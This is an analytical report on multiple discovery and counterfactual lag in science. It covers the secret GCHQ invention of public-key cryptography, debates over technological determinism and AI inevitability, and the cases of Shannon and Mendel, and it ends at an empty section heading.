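# How long major AI ideas would have waited without their originators, and what multiple discovery implies

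## What counterfactual lag means

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more people or groups find the same idea independently, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton (1963) counted as multiple discoveries both near-simultaneous finds and cases in which a scientist unknowingly rediscovered what someone else had found years before. A singleton is a discovery that, as far as anyone knows, was made only once.

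Counterfactual lag is how much later someone else would have discovered an idea if its originator had not. If Alice finds something in March 2017, and Bob would otherwise have found it in March 2019, the lag is two years. Nobody can observe the second date, so almost every figure for a lag is an estimate. People want the figure because it affects how they assign credit and choose what to work on. The LessWrong forum thread *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* opens with the argument that a discovery probably had little impact of its own if someone else would soon have made it.

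A related term is replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have produced the same result if a given person or group had not. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, illustrates it with a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. If the surgeon had turned the job down, another would probably have taken it, so the surgeon's own contribution is smaller than 100 lives. The charity now gave the argument less weight, partly because a skilled job often stays empty when the obvious candidate declines. An idea can also have a short lag without being fully replaceable, because a substitute might arrive within a month but be rather different.

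The question arises in artificial intelligence because different groups found several of its main ideas within months of each other. The cases involve some technical terms. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers by repeatedly correcting them against examples. A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues and can therefore write. The text a user gives it is the prompt. Training compute is the total arithmetic that training takes, most of which runs on GPUs, chips first designed for graphics that do many calculations at once. GPT-3, a language model that the company OpenAI presented in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable numbers and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI built on a successor to GPT-3 and released in November 2022, brought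 language models to the general public.

Four AI ideas come up repeatedly in this report. The transformer is the network design behind most modern language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people are likely to prefer. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. A tool-using agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, such as a search or a program call, and reads the result.

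### Observed gap, follower gap and adoption lag

The observed gap is the recorded time between two independent discoveries of the same idea. For a single pair, it is an upper bound on the lag. If Bob worked independently of Alice and finished eight months after her, then without Alice the idea would have arrived at most eight months later. It might have arrived sooner, because a third person may have dropped the problem after reading Alice's paper.

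The average gap across many pairs of independent discoveries is a poor guide to how long ideas would have waited. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that people who could rediscover an idea are likely to hear about it once it is public and then work on something else. Suppose that publication follows discovery by a year and that everyone in the field keeps up with the journals. The record then can't include gaps much longer than a year, whatever the true lags are. A field whose ideas would typically have waited twenty years would show the same short gaps as one whose ideas would have waited two years, only fewer of them. The useful quantity is therefore the rediscovery rate, the chance per year that someone else finds an idea that is not yet public.

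Publicity suppresses rediscovery to varying degrees. Clancy cites work by Lück and colleagues on the US patent office, which began disclosing applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted the patent. After the change, applications that infringed on pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%. Inventors evidently miss much of the patent record. Researchers in a small field who read each other's papers within days probably miss less of each other's work.

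A singleton has no observed gap. Perhaps nobody else was close, or perhaps a rival was weeks away and gave up on seeing the announcement. Merton leaned heavily towards the second explanation, writing in 1961 that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). The historian John Hedley Brooke reports one of Merton's better arguments, that scientists worry so much about priority that they must expect rivals. This is evidence that scientists fear rivals, but it doesn't show whether those rivals were days or years behind.

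The follower gap is the time a rival takes to match a result it already knows to be possible. An example is the months other laboratories needed to build models like GPT-3 after OpenAI described it. Those laboratories knew that the approach worked, roughly how to do it and that it was worth the money. A group without the example would have had to proceed without knowing any of this, so the follower gap will usually be shorter than the counterfactual lag. It can be longer if a rival already had the same idea but lacked the GPUs or saw no reason to hurry.

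The adoption lag is the time between the discovery of an idea and its wide use. In the 1940s the geneticist Barbara McClintock argued from crosses of maize plants that some genetic elements change position. According to a contributor to *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, most of the field dismissed the claim until molecular biology confirmed it in the 1960s and 1970s. We can't infer from how long geneticists took to believe her when someone else would have found the moving elements without McClintock, which might have been in 1950 or in 1975.

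Neglect occasionally reveals the real lag. Few people noticed Gregor Mendel's laws of inheritance until several scientists rediscovered them decades later. To the extent that those scientists worked without his results, the interval is close to a true counterfactual lag. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished, and others later made them too. Secrecy has the same effect, and classified government documents carry dates that can be used to measure the lag.

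### The breadth of the description

A counterfactual lag depends on how the discovery is described, and any discovery can be described in several ways. A transformer, for example, takes a weighted average over its inputs. For each word, it mixes in information from other words, giving more weight to the relevant ones. Many designs fit that broad description. A description of the complete architecture is much narrower, because it specifies which operations the network performs, in what order, and which familiar components it leaves out. Many researchers might have found the weighted average even if few were on course to assemble the whole design.

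If both descriptions refer to one paper with one date, the broad one cannot have the longer lag, because anyone who finds the complete architecture has also found the weighted average. This rule does not hold if different people first found the parts on different dates.

Sociologists have argued for a century about what counts as the same idea. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a well-known list of multiples in 1922, and critics attacked it as vague on this point. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* describes a modern attempt by Michaël Bikard, who collected 10,927 pairs of scientific papers that other papers regularly cite side by side. Bikard scored each pair on four measures, including the similarity of the wording and the number of months between publication dates, and let users of the data choose their own threshold for calling two papers twins. This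 approach is sensible, but it still leaves a choice to make. Broad descriptions of an idea give shorter lags than narrow ones, so someone who thinks inventions are inevitable and someone who admires inventors can each pick descriptions that favor their view, even if all their dates are correct.

### A case where the world did wait: public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s cryptographers assumed that two people who wanted to exchange secret messages first had to share a secret, the key. Armed forces needed enormous numbers of keys, which couriers had to carry. James Ellis, who worked at the Communications-Electronics Security Group, part of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for a way round this because it seemed so clearly impossible. He then read a 1944 Bell Telephone Laboratories report, which proposed that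 the person receiving a telephone call should add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. An eavesdropper would hear only noise, and the caller would need no key. The report showed Ellis that secrecy was possible without a shared secret if the recipient took part in the encryption.

Ellis (1970), in *The Possibility of Secure Non-Secret Digital Encryption*, carried the idea over to digital messages with a proof that uses three enormous look-up tables, all of them public:

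1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x, to the sender.
2. The sender uses x and the second table to turn the message p into a scrambled message z, and sends z back.
3. The recipient uses k and the third table to turn z back into p.

An interceptor sees x and z but not k, and if the tables are large and random enough, the fastest way to recover k or p is to search them. Nobody could build such tables, because for a 100-bit message and a 100-bit key, the second table would need 2²⁰⁰ entries. Ellis had shown that a solution could exist, but he had no practical one.

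*A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973) described a scheme in which the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends the product N to the sender. The sender raises the message to the power N, divides by N and sends back the remainder. The recipient, who knows P and Q, can easily reverse this step, but anyone else has to factorise N, which takes far too long when the primes are large. Two months later a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, described a different scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). The two sides pass the message between them three times, and each applies and then removes its own secret exponent.

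GCHQ kept all of this classified until December 1997. On the 16th of that month, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (1997), in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, pointed a mailing list to Ellis's newly posted history. The US Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* confirms that Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, the best known of the public inventors, knew nothing of the British work at the time, and according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepts that the two inventions ran in parallel. Because the British discoveries were secret, they could neither help nor discourage researchers outside GCHQ. The time those researchers took to reach the same point is therefore, unusually, the counterfactual lag itself.

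The concept was rediscovered first, in a project that Ralph Merkle proposed for a computer security course in the autumn of 1974, when he was an undergraduate at Berkeley. One of the proposal's two methods was to turn a reversible encryption technique into an apparently one-way version, send that version openly, and let the other side encrypt with it. The instructor rejected the proposal. Merkle dropped the course and submitted a paper to a journal in August 1975. The journal first rejected it on the advice of a reviewer who thought it dangerous to send key information in the clear, and took almost three years to print it. By then Diffie and Hellman (1976) had published the concept in *New Directions in Cryptography*, which its journal received on 3 June 1976 and printed that November. From January 1970, the wait was a little under five years to Merkle's proposal and six years and ten months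 to Diffie and Hellman's publication. Counterfactual lag is defined by when an idea is found, so the shorter figure applies, although readers of the open literature had to wait the longer time.

The dates are clearer for Cocks's method. Rivest, Shamir and Adleman described the system now known as RSA in *A Method for Obtaining Digital Signatures and Public-key Cryptosystems*, an MIT memo of 4 April 1977. RSA replaces Cocks's exponent N with a number that the recipient can choose, a difference that Ellis rightly calls superficial. The memo came three years and four and a half months after Cocks's version of 20 November 1973. The lag was therefore longer for the broad concept than for the specific method, the reverse of what one would expect if both had come from one paper.

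The remaining overlap is harder to date. In Diffie–Hellman key exchange, both sides know a number x. One side picks a secret a and sends xᵃ, the other picks a secret b and sends xᵇ, and each raises what it receives to its own secret power. Both now have xᵃᵇ to use as a key, and an eavesdropper cannot feasibly work it out. The arithmetic takes place in a finite number system, which makes it hard to undo. Williamson's *Thoughts on Cheaper Non-Secret Encryption* (1976) gives the same method, but it is dated 10 August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman submitted theirs, so on the documents alone Diffie and Hellman were first. Williamson admits in the note that he put off writing it partly because he had "come to doubt the whole theory". Ellis recalls that Williamson had the idea much earlier than he wrote it down, and places it after the scheme of January 1974. If both recollections are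 right, the lag is less than two years and five months.

| Part of the idea | Date inside GCHQ | Date outside | Counterfactual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a shared key, as a concept | January 1970 | Autumn 1974 | Just under 5 years |
| A working method based on factorising | 20 November 1973 | 4 April 1977 | 3 years 4½ months |
| Key exchange with secret powers | After 21 January 1974; written up 10 August 1976 | By 3 June 1976 | Under 2 years 5 months, possibly none |
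| Digital signatures | None known | By 3 June 1976 | Not computable |

Cocks and Williamson both date Ellis's report to January 1970. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) gives the year as 1960, a misprint that would add a decade to the first row.

The other intervals are very different from these figures. GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method. Outside GCHQ, Diffie and Hellman described the search for a good public-key system as "still largely open", and Rivest and colleagues had one five months after that paper appeared in print. Both intervals began with a published or circulated idea, so they resemble follower gaps, but the first was about nine times as long as the second. The most likely reason is that far more people could read a journal than a classified report. Military adoption came at least ten years after Ellis's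 report. Schneier notes that the first military device to use public-key cryptography, the STU-III secure telephone, dates from the 1980s.

The last row of the table concerns framing, meaning the form, purpose and name under which an idea first appears. Diffie and Hellman wrote for commercial computer networks, where strangers need to agree on a key and contracts need signatures. They asked for a digital message that anyone could check but only one person could have produced, and they showed how to get it from any public-key system. Neither Cocks's note nor Williamson's two notes mention signatures. Schneier's explanation is that soldiers deal with people already in their chain of command and seldom need to prove anything to a stranger. He overstates the case when he also claims that the British never saw their invention as a solution to key management. Ellis's history begins with the armed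 forces' trouble with key material, and his 1970 report names the remote setting of keys as a very worthwhile use.

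## The case that the same ideas would have come anyway

GCHQ kept public-key cryptography secret, but people outside the agency found it within five years. Technological determinists, who think technologies arrive in roughly a fixed order and form whatever individuals choose, would say that invention normally goes this way, and that this case is unusual mainly because both sides left dated documents. Cautious determinists claim only that somebody would have found each idea eventually. Bolder ones add that it would have come soon and in much the same form, and that nobody could have stopped it.

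### From a list of coincidences to a theory

The usual starting point is the list of multiple discoveries that Ogburn and Thomas published in 1922, which has nearly 150 cases by Clancy's count. They took the cases mostly from histories of the sciences. For example, four observers discovered sunspots in 1611, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier both worked out Neptune's position before any astronomer had recognised it as a planet. In *What Technology Wants*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2010) quotes their argument about the electric railroad, which at least six men claimed to have invented. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that this combination was inevitable once railroads and electric motors existed.

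An obvious combination like this one would probably have come anyway. Other entries support that conclusion less clearly. Ogburn and Thomas paired Kant (1755) with Laplace (1796) for the theory that the solar system condensed from a cloud, and Saccheri (1733) with Lobachevsky (1840) for a result in geometry. Such pairs show that two people can reach an idea separately, but without the first person, the idea might have waited 41 or 107 years.

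In 1961 Merton extended the argument to singletons, reversing the burden of proof by calling them "the residual cases, requiring special explanation", as quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*. Kelly cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard as an example of a rival who dropped out. Hadamard wrote that he had begun on a set of questions, saw that several authors were following the same line, and turned to something else. His work on those questions would not appear in any list of multiples, however close he was to a result.

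In his 1963 paper, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned to the problem. Determinists who cite him tend to forget the need for investigators. If the tools exist but hardly anyone is working on the problem, his thesis gives no reason to expect the discovery soon. He also accounted for talent, treating a scientific genius as the equivalent of "a considerable array of other scientists". Without the genius, the field has to wait until enough lesser scientists have done the same work between them, and Merton didn't estimate how long that would take.

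Merton liked to point out that his hypothesis was itself a multiple discovery. Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all noticed that scientists make the same discoveries independently, and all had drawn some version of his conclusion. But in the same paper he complained that the idea had barely developed, because each new finder only restated it. This makes it an awkward example for a determinist, since many people found the idea but almost none of them built on it for more than a century.

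### Inevitable ideas with accidental details

Kelly's version of determinism separates an idea from the form it takes. He cites a history of Edison's electric light that lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. Their bulbs differed in filament shape, wire material, current strength and base design. Kelly concludes that the incandescent bulb was bound to be invented, but that no particular design was inevitable.

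The inventor Danny Hillis gave Kevin Kelly rough numbers for how many people reach each stage of an invention. Perhaps ten thousand people think of using electricity for lighting. A thousand of them imagine a glowing wire in a sealed bulb, a hundred work out the practical details, ten build a lamp that works reliably, and one gets the world to adopt it. Hillis meant the figures as a metaphor, but they help show why an invention described broadly has many more potential inventors than one described narrowly. Kelly puts the chance of Edison being the inventor at one in 10,000, as if Edison were picked at random from everyone who had ever thought of electric light. That is too low, because Edison had a laboratory, money and a plan for a whole electrical system.

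Kelly's best example comes from the Second World War. Physicists use the four-factor formula to work out whether a nuclear chain reaction can sustain itself. Spencer Weart, a physicist who compared the wartime programmes, found that six teams had derived it separately, three in the United States and one each in France, Germany and the Soviet Union. Secrecy kept any team from discouraging the others by publishing, so this evidence is much cleaner than the usual list of rival claims. If any one team had missed the formula, the other five would still have had it. However, all six teams started from the published discovery of nuclear fission, and governments were paying them to hurry. Both of Merton's conditions therefore held to an extreme degree, and few ideas have six well-funded teams pursuing them at once.

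The six formulas also differed in notation, emphasis and assumptions. Four teams regarded theirs only as theory, two used theirs in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb. Kelly (2009), in *Progression of the Inevitable*, an earlier draft of the chapter, says that the particulars often matter more to us than the inevitable part. He also gives the example of the transistor, which two German physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented two months after Bell Labs did. Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory, while American companies invested heavily in semiconductors. So although the second inventors were only two months behind, they might not have done the same things with the transistor as the first.

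Kelly is less careful with Einstein. He quotes the biographer Walter Isaacson, who thought someone else would have found special relativity, but "not for at least ten years or more". Kelly concludes from this that the greatest geniuses can get ahead of the inevitable by "maybe 10 years", although Isaacson gave ten years as the minimum.

### The argument applied to AI

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make the boldest version of the case in *The future of AI is already written*. They work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They expect "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone decides. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where people can put barriers in the water's way but it still reaches the valley floor. They see a false choice between building AI tools that assist workers and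 building autonomous agents that replace them, though many people hope developers will choose the tools.

Laid out in steps, with the evidence for each, the argument runs as follows.

1. Technologies depend on earlier technologies. Nobody could make a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses, or light a house electrically before someone could generate electricity. These dependencies form a tree that nobody designed.
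2. Independent inventors often reach the same point at about the same time, so multiples are common. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered in 1886 how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and passing a current through it. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain that April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone.
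3. Invention therefore follows quickly once the prerequisites exist. The evidence here is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022. Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company Nvidia that enough compute for a model of that level first became available around 2020.
4. A problem usually has only one efficient solution, so societies that never meet converge on the same technologies. When Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development, he found irrigation, street grids, the concept of zero, currency, tax officials and a standing army. Vertebrates and cephalopods likewise evolved similar eyes separately.
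5. If a technology brings quick, overwhelming advantages that nothing else can supply, somebody will build it despite attempts at prevention. States stockpiled nuclear weapons in spite of international efforts to limit them. Smugglers defeated Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American controls on encryption in the 1990s collapsed within five years.
6. Steering such a technology can therefore only delay it.

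Barnett and colleagues argue that autonomous AI is a technology of this kind. A vacuum cleaner needs a person in the room to use it, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They think the same holds for nearly every job, so companies that replace workers will outcompete companies that assist them. In their view, the only real choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

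### From "found twice" to "found soon"

The dependency tree is hard to dispute, but it only limits how early an invention can come. Lenses had to precede telescopes, but knowing this doesn't let us predict whether the telescope would follow in ten years or five hundred. Barnett and colleagues use cases of multiple discovery to argue that inventions come soon after they become possible. This assumes that the famous pairs are typical of inventions in general. A collection of famous pairs can't establish that, because it leaves out the ideas that only one person was close to. Estimating how common those ideas are requires a rate of multiple discovery.

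The gaps in these examples also depend on which events one dates. Von Ohain and Whittle ran their engines a month apart, but Whittle had applied for a patent on a jet engine in January 1930, more than seven years earlier. For the telephone, Barnett and colleagues list Bell's papers as the fifth entry of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, while Kelly has Gray applying three hours before Bell. The order matters little because the gap is only a few hours in either account. It matters more that Bell had filed a full application, while Gray had filed only a caveat, a notice of an invention he had yet to finish. Hall and Héroult are the cleanest pair in the essay, since they used the same method in the same year and neither knew of the other.

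In some well-known cases, a discovery came long after the instrument that made it possible. Kelly himself says that several people saw the moons of Jupiter within a year of the telescope's invention, but nobody saw microbes until 200 years after the microscope's, because nobody expected them. The usual dates, around 1600 for the microscope and the 1670s for Antonie van Leeuwenhoek's observations, put the delay at about 75 years, which is still long.

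Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply published the same month as the Mechanize essay, lists longer delays. In the second century BC, Greek craftsmen built a geared machine for tracking the heavens, and nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Drago accepts that multiples are common and that people who look at one new technology will often see the next one at the same time, but he denies that this amounts to a law.

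A determinist can answer that the later societies no longer had the prerequisites. The workshops had closed, the people with the skills had died, and there were fewer rich customers for geared models of the sky. Kelly allows for this answer by saying that a discovery needs suitable beliefs, expectations, vocabulary, funds and appreciation as well as tools. The list is reasonable, but it weakens the argument. If the prerequisites include expecting the discovery, wanting it and paying for it, we can hardly tell that they were all in place until the invention appears, so the claim that invention follows quickly becomes almost impossible to refute. One person can also supply some of these prerequisites, for example by persuading colleagues that a neglected problem is worth their time, and so change the date of whatever they find.

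The GPT-4 figure is the essay's only evidence of this kind about AI, and it is weak. It measures how long OpenAI took once there were enough chips, not how much later anyone else would have built such a model without OpenAI's example. The estimate also assumes that the transformer already existed, so it can't show that someone else would have invented it on time. Inventions like the transformer make learning more efficient, which reduces the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level. With a worse network design, the same performance would have taken more chips, and there wouldn't have been enough of them until after 2020.

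### The same order and the same form

Barnett and colleagues include the wheel among the inventions that civilisations arrived at independently. Drago replies that the Aztecs knew of the wheel and put it on toys, yet never used it for transport. Some historians explain this by the lack of draught animals. Drago objects that people can push wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but used them as pack animals. Determinists could add steep terrain or cheap human porters to the explanation, but each addition slightly narrows the rule that similar problems bring similar solutions.

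The wheeled toys show that someone in Mesoamerica did think of the wheel, so the Aztec case is mostly one of an idea that wasn't adopted. It is much stronger evidence against the determinist claim that societies end up using the same technologies than against the claim that somebody will think of them.

Kelly measured how closely the order of invention matched in different parts of the world. The archaeologist John Troeng had catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in Africa, in western Eurasia, and in east Asia and Australia. People in the Americas also came up with 22 of them. With a statistician's help, Kelly found that the sequences had a correlation of 0.93 across the first three regions and 0.85 across all four, where 1 would mean identical order.

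Those figures are high partly because of how the test was designed. The catalogue contains only innovations that recurred in at least three regions, so it leaves out anything that only one region found. It also spans tens of thousands of years, so sequences will match well as long as the very old inventions come before the much newer ones, even if the order within any shorter period is jumbled. The result also concerns only the order of inventions, not their timing. By Kelly's own account, West Africans made steel centuries before the Chinese did. Two regions can follow the same sequence a thousand years apart, so a match in order doesn't measure the counterfactual lag.

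The same invention can also appear twice and have quite different effects. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but they needed thousands of characters where European printers needed a few dozen letters, and movable type changed Europe far more quickly than it changed China. Determinists can reply that the difference eventually disappeared, since a computer now sets Chinese as easily as English, but this took several hundred years.

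The example of eyes doesn't settle the matter either. Drago observes that many species fail to converge: spiders have eight eyes while humans have two, and birds can fly while humans can't. The similarity between a squid's eye and a human's shows that evolution can reach the same good design from two starting points. To show that there is only one good design, Barnett and colleagues would also have to account for the animals that see well enough with a different one.

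Their conclusion depends on this premise more than the historical examples suggest. Kelly could agree that somebody was bound to invent powerful AI and still leave open whether it would assist workers or replace them, since he may count that among the details that are not inevitable. The example of Bell and Gray doesn't help decide the question. Barnett and colleagues have to rely on their economic argument that replacing people will always be more competitive in the long run, and multiple discovery is not evidence for or against that forecast.

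### Whether steering only delays

Barnett and colleagues address the two obvious counterexamples, nuclear power and human cloning. They say countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, oil and gas did the same job for nearly the same price. They treat human cloning as a real exception so far, but say it would take decades or centuries to give anyone a competitive advantage, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible.

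Drago objects that the essay's claim narrows. Early on, the essay claims that technologies appear almost spontaneously once conditions allow. By the time it discusses cloning, it claims only that technologies with overwhelming advantages are certain to appear. He also thinks the narrower claim can't be disproved, because if people could have developed a technology and didn't, a determinist can always say that its advantages must have been too small or too slow.

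The second objection is good as long as determinists judge the advantages in hindsight. They could answer it by naming technologies in advance, as Barnett and colleagues have done with AI that fully replaces human workers. But they give no deadline, so their prediction would not strictly be wrong if AI were still used mainly as an assistant in 2060.

People also disagree about whether the order in which technologies arrive can be changed. Drago argues that people can develop protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development. His main example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised while it was still uncompetitive. As producers made more solar panels, they learned to make them more cheaply, and the panels eventually competed with fossil fuels on price. If a technology gets cheaper because people use it, early choices partly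 determine which solution is efficient later. In the Mechanize metaphor, the water reshapes the valley as it runs. A determinist can answer that solar cells would have found buyers without subsidies, only later, but a delay to one technology can change the order if its rivals arrive on time.

Individual decisions can matter on a larger scale too. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be false and did not report it as an attack. A nuclear war then would have changed the course of technology for a very long time. Determinists can fairly restrict their claim to histories without such a catastrophe, and most decisions by researchers are nothing like Petrov's. But the future is then fixed only if a number of people avoid terrible mistakes.

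Drago also argues that people's choices sped up AI. Google published the transformer when keeping it secret might have been more profitable, OpenAI began as a nonprofit funded by donations, and it released ChatGPT although most of its staff, according to Drago, did not expect it to succeed. He concludes that the world is decades closer to general intelligence as a result, and notes that expert forecasts of the time remaining have shrunk tenfold since 2020. The forecasts can't support this conclusion, because they show that AI progressed faster than experts had expected, which could have happened without any of the three decisions.

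Drago's last piece of evidence is that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher a billion dollars, was turned down, and then offered about $1.5 billion. He reasons that no company does this in a field with plenty of talent, and that Mechanize would hardly need to recruit engineers for something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues can easily answer the point about recruiting, because they openly say they want to hasten automation. A company in a close race might pay what Meta offered to be a few months ahead of its rivals, so the offer is compatible with a very short counterfactual lag.

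## The case that discovery depends on who is looking

Opponents of determinism think an important idea can be discoverable for decades before somebody with the right interests pursues it. They cite discoveries made long after they became possible, and groups of scientists who lost contact and went on to study different things. They also object that determinists argue from lists of famous multiple discoveries, which can't show how often a discoverer had no rival.

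### Ideas that nobody picked up

In 1899 the mathematician Frank Morley found that if you divide each angle of any triangle into three equal parts, the neighbouring dividing lines meet at three points that form an equilateral triangle. Greek geometers could have proved this 2,000 years earlier. The delay is only weak evidence against determinism, because nobody had a use for the theorem, and Merton expected discoveries only where an appreciable number of people were looking. Long delays in finding important ideas would be stronger evidence.

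Contributors to the LessWrong thread tried to find highly counterfactual discoveries. The opening poster asked for ones that "nobody else was anywhere close to figuring out" and suggested Claude Shannon's information theory, Einstein's special relativity, penicillin and Louis Pasteur's work on germs. The poster argued that in most of these cases other people had held some of the pieces for decades. For example, someone had noticed the antibiotic effect of mould 30 years before anyone investigated it as a medicine.

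Such figures measure how long an idea had already waited, not how much longer it would have waited without its discoverer. They are still useful evidence, because if capable people had missed an idea for twenty years, they probably weren't about to find it the next month unless something had recently changed. The arrival of computers was one such change. In 1961, Edward Lorenz noticed while running computer simulations that tiny differences at the start of a process can grow until they make it unpredictable. One contributor remarked that if this discovery had depended mainly on Lorenz, it would be a strange coincidence that it came so early in the history of computers.

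Other nominations failed when someone knew the history better. One was the cosmic microwave background, faint radiation left over from the early universe. A group at Princeton was already preparing to look for it when researchers at Bell Labs found it by accident, and an astronomer had recorded signs of it in 1941. Another was superconductivity, the complete loss of electrical resistance in some very cold metals, which Heike Kamerlingh Onnes discovered in 1911. A contributor argued that others were also studying the resistance of cold metals and would soon have tried the right metals. That argument may be too hasty, since Onnes needed liquid helium for the experiment and no other laboratory produced it until 1923.

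One case shows how easily a rival can stay hidden. A contributor nominated the economist Robin Hanson and colleagues' 2021 model of how expanding alien civilisations might be spread across the universe. Another contributor then produced an unfinished 2016 draft on much the same question, which its author had abandoned because the result seemed insignificant and nobody they talked to was interested. The case only partly supports Merton, because although the draft's author did have the idea, it might have stayed unpublished without Hanson's paper.

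Contributors also rejected at least one candidate too readily. One left general relativity off a list because it had several discoverers, presumably thinking of David Hilbert, who was racing Einstein to finish the equations in 1915. But Einstein had supplied the starting principle in 1907 and had proposed with Marcel Grossmann in 1913 that gravity involves curved spacetime. Hilbert had learned about the theory from Einstein and was helping to finish it, so this was not a multiple discovery.

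Two of the surviving candidates allow a rough comparison with people who lacked the discovery. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek kept his method of making lenses secret, and according to the thread other makers took decades to match his microscopes. Chinese scholars apparently never worked out that the Earth is a sphere in the two thousand years before Jesuit missionaries brought them the idea. Some contributors doubted this, because sailors can see the top of an island before its beach, but nobody produced a Chinese record of the theory. The Chinese case is hard to generalise from, though, because most other societies that might have made the discovery could have heard of it from the Greeks.

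### Shannon's theory and Mendel's laws

Shannon published a formula in 1948 for how much information a source produces. If its possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average information per message, in bits, is

H = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

A fair coin produces one bit of information per toss. A coin that lands heads nine times out of ten produces only about 0.47 bits, because the result is usually no surprise. Both figures come from Shannon's entropy formula. Bruen (2021) notes in *New identities for the Shannon-Wiener entropy function with applications* that the mathematician Norbert Wiener arrived at the formula independently in the same year as Shannon, and that the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann had used essentially the same expression decades earlier to describe heat.

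The case for Shannon rests on what he did with the formula. He proved that every noisy channel, such as a crackling telephone line, has a maximum rate, and that below this rate a sender can make errors as rare as desired with suitable encoding. The thread's author found nothing like this in the closest earlier work, which Harry Nyquist did about 20 years before. Wiener was not obviously close to the result either. *Shannon's entropy and its Generalizations towards Statistics, Reliability and Information Science* (2019) records that the two men differed over the nature of the transmitted signal and the decision the receiver has to make. Roughly, Wiener asked how a receiver can best recover a signal that has already been sent, while Shannon also considered how the sender could design the signal.

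A determinist can reply that once Wiener had the formula, other people would have added the theorems one at a time. An admirer of Shannon in the thread comes close to agreeing. He says that Shannon opened a field and largely finished it, which usually takes five to ten people 5 to 20 years, but he doesn't claim that Shannon's first results were far ahead of everyone else's. His estimate is a guess based on how other fields developed, but it seems reasonable. If it is right, then without Shannon the formula would have arrived with almost no delay, and the whole theory perhaps a decade or more later.

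Mendel's laws make a stronger candidate. Mendel crossed varieties of pea and counted the offspring. When he crossed round peas with wrinkled ones, for example, the first generation were all round, and about a quarter of the next were wrinkled. He explained this by supposing that each plant carries two hereditary factors for a trait and passes on one at random. The work needed a garden, a lot of patience and simple arithmetic. A contributor to the thread thought someone could have done it at almost any time in the last few thousand years.

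Other people came close without seeing the pattern. Darwin crossed two forms of snapdragon and, in the second generation, counted 88 plants of the common form and 37 of the rarer one, not far from three to one. *The power of stories in Pediatrics and Genetics* credits the French botanist Charles Naudin with anticipating Mendel's results "in essence" in 1864. When the botanist Joseph Hooker told Darwin about Naudin's work, Darwin replied, "I cannot think it will hold." Naudin saw hybrids' descendants return to the parental types but did not work out the ratios, so whether Mendel had a rival in the 1860s depends on how broadly one defines the discovery.

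Mendel published his paper in 1866, and in 1900 three botanists, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak, reported similar results. *Johann Gregor Mendel* reports that all three insisted they had read Mendel only after doing their own experiments, but it expresses doubt that de Vries was entirely truthful. *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* dates Correns's first encounter with the paper to 1896, and *From natural theology to the extended synthesis* calls Tschermak's claim to priority controversial. If any of the three worked independently, the world would have had Mendel's laws by 1900 without Mendel, a delay of at most 34 years. If all three had help from his paper, the delay could have been longer.

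A determinist can point out that three people reached Mendel's result in a single year after more than three decades in which nobody did, which suggests that the field had only just become ready. By 1900 biologists had watched chromosomes divide under the microscope and were arguing about how cells carry heredity. It's a good reply, but Mendel had managed without any of this. After 1866 the change was mostly that more people cared about the question, and Mendel had cared about it early. His work also saved the world very little time, because few people saw his paper, he stopped his research after becoming an abbot, and geneticists began to build on his laws only when others were finding them anyway.

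### Science divided by the First World War

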